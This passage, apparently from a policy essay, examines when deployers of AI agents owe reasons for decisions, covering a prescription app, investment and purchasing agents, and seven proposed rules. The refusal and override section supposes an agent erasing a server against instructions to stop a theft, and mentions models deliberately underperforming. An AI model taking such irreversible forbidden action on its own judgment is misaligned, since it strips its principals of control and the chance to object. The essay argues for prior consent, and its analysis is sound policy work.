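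Sampling can show how often the app makes mistakes, but reasons can help a particular patient find a mistake in their own prescription. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 50 contain the same mistake. A random 10% sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only five contain it, the sample will miss all five about 59% of the time. Even reviewing every case may not reveal a rare harm when there are few patients. If a treatment causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will have one.

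A single sentence of explanation could reveal some mistakes that a sample misses. If the app tells a pregnant woman that it chose a retinoid cream partly because she isn't pregnant, she can avoid using a drug that doctors generally advise against in pregnancy. But she probably can't tell whether the app misread her face scan, so she would need a physician to find that mistake.

The physicians who check the sample should choose a treatment before they read the app's explanation, because a fluent explanation might persuade them. In a second study that Nonalgorithmic describes, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the AI flagged it.

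Utah's draft law doesn't count sampling, or any check after the output has reached the patient, as "meaningful review". A system that relied on such checks could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla has now. Excluding sampling seems right, since it supervises the system rather than the individual prescription.

An older Utah pilot suggests that a company can take a long time to reach the sampling stage. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and the company's physicians are supposed to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner still had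 to authorise every request in November. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinical reassessment. At Doctronic's volume, a 10% sample would contain about 26 requests a month, enough to reveal only the most common mistakes.

### A client's investments and a supplier's offer

An agent that manages a client's savings resembles a trustee, but the usual arguments for letting trustees withhold their reasons don't apply to it. The *Londonderry* judges worried that giving reasons would cause quarrels between relatives competing for the same money. A client with their own account has no such rivals, and can change the instructions or move the money after hearing the reasons.

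Explaining every trade would still be pointless if the agent makes hundreds a month. European law has a reasonable compromise. Firms that advise ordinary investors must explain how their advice suits the client's objectives, and firms that manage a portfolio must do so in periodic reports. American investment advisers must act in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest, but they have no general duty to explain each choice. For an agent, the firm should explain the strategy before the client agrees to it, provide a record of every trade, and explain, without being asked, any trade that departs from the strategy or earns the firm an extra fee. The client needs these reasons because returns depend partly on luck, which makes them a poor guide to whether the agent chose well.

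Rejecting a supplier's offer is different, because the law sets no standard for whose offer a company should accept. If a hotel chain's agent turns down a laundry firm, the laundry can look for other customers. A truthful reason might also weaken the hotel's bargaining position. If the agent replies that the bid was 8% over its limit, the laundry can calculate the limit and bid exactly that next time. Cranefield and Oren imagine agents that demand accounts from one another, but a supplier's agent would need some legitimate claim before the hotel had to respond.

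There are exceptions. Procurement law in the United States and Europe generally lets firms that bid unsuccessfully for public contracts find out why. American law also forbids companies to refuse a contract because of race, so a rejected supplier with evidence of discrimination can sue and make the company explain the refusal.

The criteria do not cover what happens when hundreds of hotels use the same agent. If the agent wrongly treats the laundry as unreliable, the laundry may lose most of its market through refusals that nobody has to explain. No single hotel can see the pattern, but the agent's supplier can, so the supplier should have to explain it to a regulator. This is the only one of the six cases in which the deployer is the wrong party to ask for an explanation.

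### Refusing an instruction and overriding one

An agent can depart from its instructions by refusing to do something or by doing something else instead. A refusal is usually reversible, because the principal can get the task done another way once they know about it.

Developers' rules for refusals require notice but not reasons. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), which the company uses in training, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It also shouldn't deliberately do worse work while pretending to do its best. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, they should similarly be clear about which part of a request they aren't fulfilling, but whether they should explain why depends on the circumstances.

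This is a sensible minimum, because a model that explained exactly why it had refused a dangerous request could help someone rephrase it, and a business may have a legitimate reason to keep its instructions confidential. But the developers' rules don't replace the law. If a bank's agent says only that it can't help with a loan, the bank may have violated Regulation B even though the agent followed the developer's rule.

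Overriding an instruction can be much more serious. Suppose a company tells its agent never to erase a particular server, and the agent notices an intruder copying customer records from that server. Erasing the server would stop the theft, but explaining the decision afterward would not bring the data back. The agent should therefore give its reasons first and wait for permission. In the meantime, it could disconnect the server from the network, which the company can undo in a minute.

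The closest legal model is the rule in *Loudermill* and *Trump v. Cook* that a person must hear the charge and have a chance to answer before losing a job. The principal is in a similar position, since an objection is useful only if it comes before the agent acts. The agent should identify the instruction, explain why it wants to depart from it, list the alternatives it considered and say which effects the principal couldn't undo. Anthropic's constitution similarly advises Claude to pause for confirmation before a destructive action, and to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action of its own.

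The criteria can conflict when the instruction is unlawful. Explaining a refusal to the principal might help a wrongdoer hide the evidence, while going straight to the authorities could ruin an innocent person if the agent has misunderstood. The agent would avoid the worst of both outcomes if it told the principal it was declining, without explaining why, and kept a record that the principal can't alter. An overseer would still need some reason to check that record.

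### Legal alignment

The rules developers write for AI systems have no democratic authority. Kolt and colleagues complain that companies write them with too little public input and often don't make clear how they chose the principles. They propose "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems themselves to follow legal rules, principles and methods, whereas ordinary regulation places duties on the companies that build and use AI. They regard legal alignment as a minimum that other safeguards would supplement.

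One proposal describes three ways to use law in designing AI agents. Developers could train agents to obey the rules that would apply to a human in the same position, even where the law doesn't apply to AI. An agent that marketed a product, for instance, would avoid fraudulent claims about it. Agents could also use lawyers' methods of interpretation when their instructions don't cover a new situation. Finally, developers could borrow legal concepts to deal with problems of trust, reliability and cooperation.

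The first approach works for a duty to give reasons only if someone specifies which kind of human decision-maker the agent resembles. A lender must explain a refusal, while a family trustee and a juror need not explain their decisions. Telling a purchasing agent to behave like a law-abiding person doesn't settle whether it owes a supplier an explanation. The developer also has to decide whether American or European rules apply if an Ohio company's agent rejects someone in Munich. Kolt and colleagues list jurisdiction among the choices that designers must make.

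The second approach provides a reason specific to agents for recording explanations. Kolt and colleagues mention systems that guide an agent with stored earlier decisions. As Schauer argued, a bare result is a poor guide to the next case because it doesn't show which facts mattered. An agent that consults a thousand past refusals recorded without reasons can pick up superficial similarities between them, but it may not learn the rule.

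Legal alignment could help deployers comply. For example, a bank would prefer an agent that reliably drafts the notices Regulation B requires. But a person who receives a bad notice needs someone to complain about, and training an agent to obey the law doesn't provide one.

### Cheap to write and slow to read

Justice Marshall wrote that giving reasons isn't burdensome. That is truer of an AI agent than of the university he was writing about, because an agent can produce a paragraph in seconds. For the same reason, the Privy Council's fear that a universal duty to give reasons would cause chaos in routine administration applies less to agents.

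But somebody has to read the explanations. Baum and colleagues' correspondence agent handles dozens of messages an hour. At 40 an hour around the clock and half a minute per explanation, its principal would need eight hours a day to read them. She would soon stop reading or start approving everything, and would have gained nothing by delegating.

Baum and colleagues would instead have the principal write an "agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda contains rules, constraints, values and conditions for asking a human. Afterwards the principal inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, then revises the agenda. Most of the reasoning is then stated as general policy, which a person can read once. This approach also helps to show whether a failure occurred because the principal left out a rule, the agent misinterpreted or disobeyed one, or the inspection missed the problem.

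An agent's records can also be far more complete than a human's. Lord Justice Harman's worry that trustees would stop keeping minutes doesn't apply, because software can log every document an agent opens and every message it sends, and the deployer can prevent the agent from turning the log off. The log shows what information the agent had and what it did, but doesn't prove which facts were decisive. It will also often contain other people's private information, so the deployer can't give it to everyone who asks.

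The position would change again if reading long explanations took little effort. A rejected applicant's own agent could search one for errors and draft a complaint. That would help people who can't afford a lawyer, but it could also produce the flood of speculative challenges that Mr Justice Sedley associated with "the captious".

The largest change is that one policy may decide millions of cases. In Schauer's account, an official who gives a reason is committed to treating similar cases alike, but a human official may forget or change their mind. A company can apply the same version of an agent to every case and test whether it keeps to the stated reason. If one person's complaint succeeds, the company should therefore look for everyone else with the same problem. Cranefield and Oren list a guarantee that a failure will not happen again as a possible remedy. This is more realistic for software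 because a correction can reach every copy of an agent at once.

### A candidate set of rules

The following rules would apply the law's criteria to agents and add what those criteria leave out:

1. The deployer owes any reasons, and the developer must give the deployer the information it needs to provide them.
2. If an agent turns someone down or takes something away from them, the deployer must tell them promptly.
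3. The deployer must also give that person specific reasons if a legal standard limits the grounds for the decision and somebody can correct it, or if legislation requires reasons for decisions of that kind. A recommendation counts as a decision if people normally follow it.
4. The principal can ask for a record of what the agent did and for reasons. The deployer must volunteer reasons when the agent departs from its instructions or has a conflict of interest.
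5. Before an irreversible departure from its instructions, the agent must give its reasons and wait for the principal's consent. While it waits, it may take only reversible steps to prevent harm.
6. Where nobody has a right to reasons under rule 3, the deployer must still explain itself to a court or regulator if there is evidence of a forbidden motive. The supplier of a shared agent must do so if the agent has shut someone out of much of a market.
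7. A reason counts only if changing the facts it cites, separately or together, would have changed the decision. The deployer must check this at the time and keep the results until nobody can challenge the decision any longer.

If disclosing a reason would help someone commit fraud or would expose another person's secrets, the deployer could give it to a regulator instead. The EU already has a similar procedure for trade secrets.

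### Where the rules might fail

The rules give an answer in all six cases, but the answer on lending comes from a statutory list. A refused borrower would get reasons while a rejected job applicant usually wouldn't, as in American law today. A legislature could remove this inconsistency by requiring reasons wherever mistakes are common and the affected person is well placed to spot them. That would probably cover much of hiring. The duty would have to apply to human recruiters too. Otherwise employers could avoid it by having humans make the rejections.

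Several of the rules depend on thresholds that are hard to set. Someone would have to decide what share of a market is "much" of it, and how often people must follow a recommendation before it counts as a decision. The deployer at least already holds records that show how often people follow a recommendation. Rule 7 requires the check at the time of the decision because developers retire old models, so a bank may be unable to rerun an agent two years later.

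Rule 5 will sometimes do harm. If the intruder had already got past the network controls, erasing the server might have been the only way to protect the customers, and an agent that waited for an answer would have let the theft continue. The principal can reduce this harm by deciding in advance what the agent may do in an emergency, which is one use for Baum and colleagues' agenda. Without such permission, the rule allows some preventable losses to avoid irreversible mistakes by agents that wrongly believe there is an emergency.

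A deployer could evade the rules by never formally refusing anyone. Its agent might keep asking an applicant for more documents until the applicant gives up. Regulation B partly deals with this for lenders, and a general rule could treat a long delay as a refusal.

Companies might also describe irreversible actions as reversible. An agent that sells a client's shares can buy them back, but perhaps at a much higher price. A better test would be whether the principal can return to the same position at little cost.

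A subtler tactic is to give an agent instructions so broad that nothing counts as a departure. A company could put itself in the position of Connecticut's pardons board by telling its agent to use its best judgment. This wouldn't defeat rule 3, because the standard there comes from the law and a vague instruction can't remove it. It would weaken rule 5, but that would mostly hurt the principal who wrote the instruction. The tactic would work best against outsiders in fields where the law sets no standard and the rules give them little protection beyond rule 6.

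Finally, a deployer can state only the least embarrassing of several true reasons. Rule 7 excludes reasons that made no difference to the decision, but a refusal may have five causes that each made a difference. A regulator could sample the notices and compare them with the deployer's test results, much as Nolla's physicians sample its prescriptions.

### Reasons for everything, outcome tests and strict liability

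It makes more sense for agents to record everything they do, and explain it when someone has a use for the explanation, than to explain everything. Universal explanations would make the important ones harder to find and reveal bargaining limits to competitors. They would also give companies an easy way to win trust, which is the danger that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identified. Some people may still want reasons for everything, since agents can give them so easily. The best argument for this is that people who don't know they have been wronged won't ask. A prompt notice meets much of that concern, because someone who learns of a refusal can then decide whether to pursue it.

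Outcome testing, by contrast, doesn't rely on what an agent says about itself. A regulator can give an agent 10,000 applications that differ only in the applicant's race and count the refusals for each race. The results are much stronger evidence of whether the agent discriminates than letters citing "length of residence". But a test of accuracy requires a known right answer, which investment decisions and parole predictions often lack. Testing also does little for individuals. If an agent reviews a million people's benefits and is right 98% of the time, a test may show that about 20,000 decisions were wrong without showing which ones. The man whose sister's wages passed through his account needs to know why the city thinks he is ineligible, and the test can't tell him.

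Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes however careful the company was, so the agent's reasons don't affect the result. This works well for physical injuries, such as a burn from a wrongly prescribed cream. Utah's draft law doesn't go that far, because an injured patient would still have to bring a malpractice claim, which normally requires proof of substandard care. Strict liability works less well for refusals. A rejected borrower would have to show that the bank should have lent the money, which is difficult without knowing why it didn't. A bank that had to pay for every mistaken refusal might also approve loans that people can't repay.

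Baum and colleagues propose a different kind of strictness, in which a principal must answer for what an agent does even without being at fault, because the principal could have taken precautions. The principal must account for the outcome but doesn't necessarily have to pay. This rule would fit the case of the company whose agent erased a server against instructions. The company would owe the customers who lost data an account of what it had told the agent, what the agent did and what has changed since. A court could decide separately whether they should also get money.
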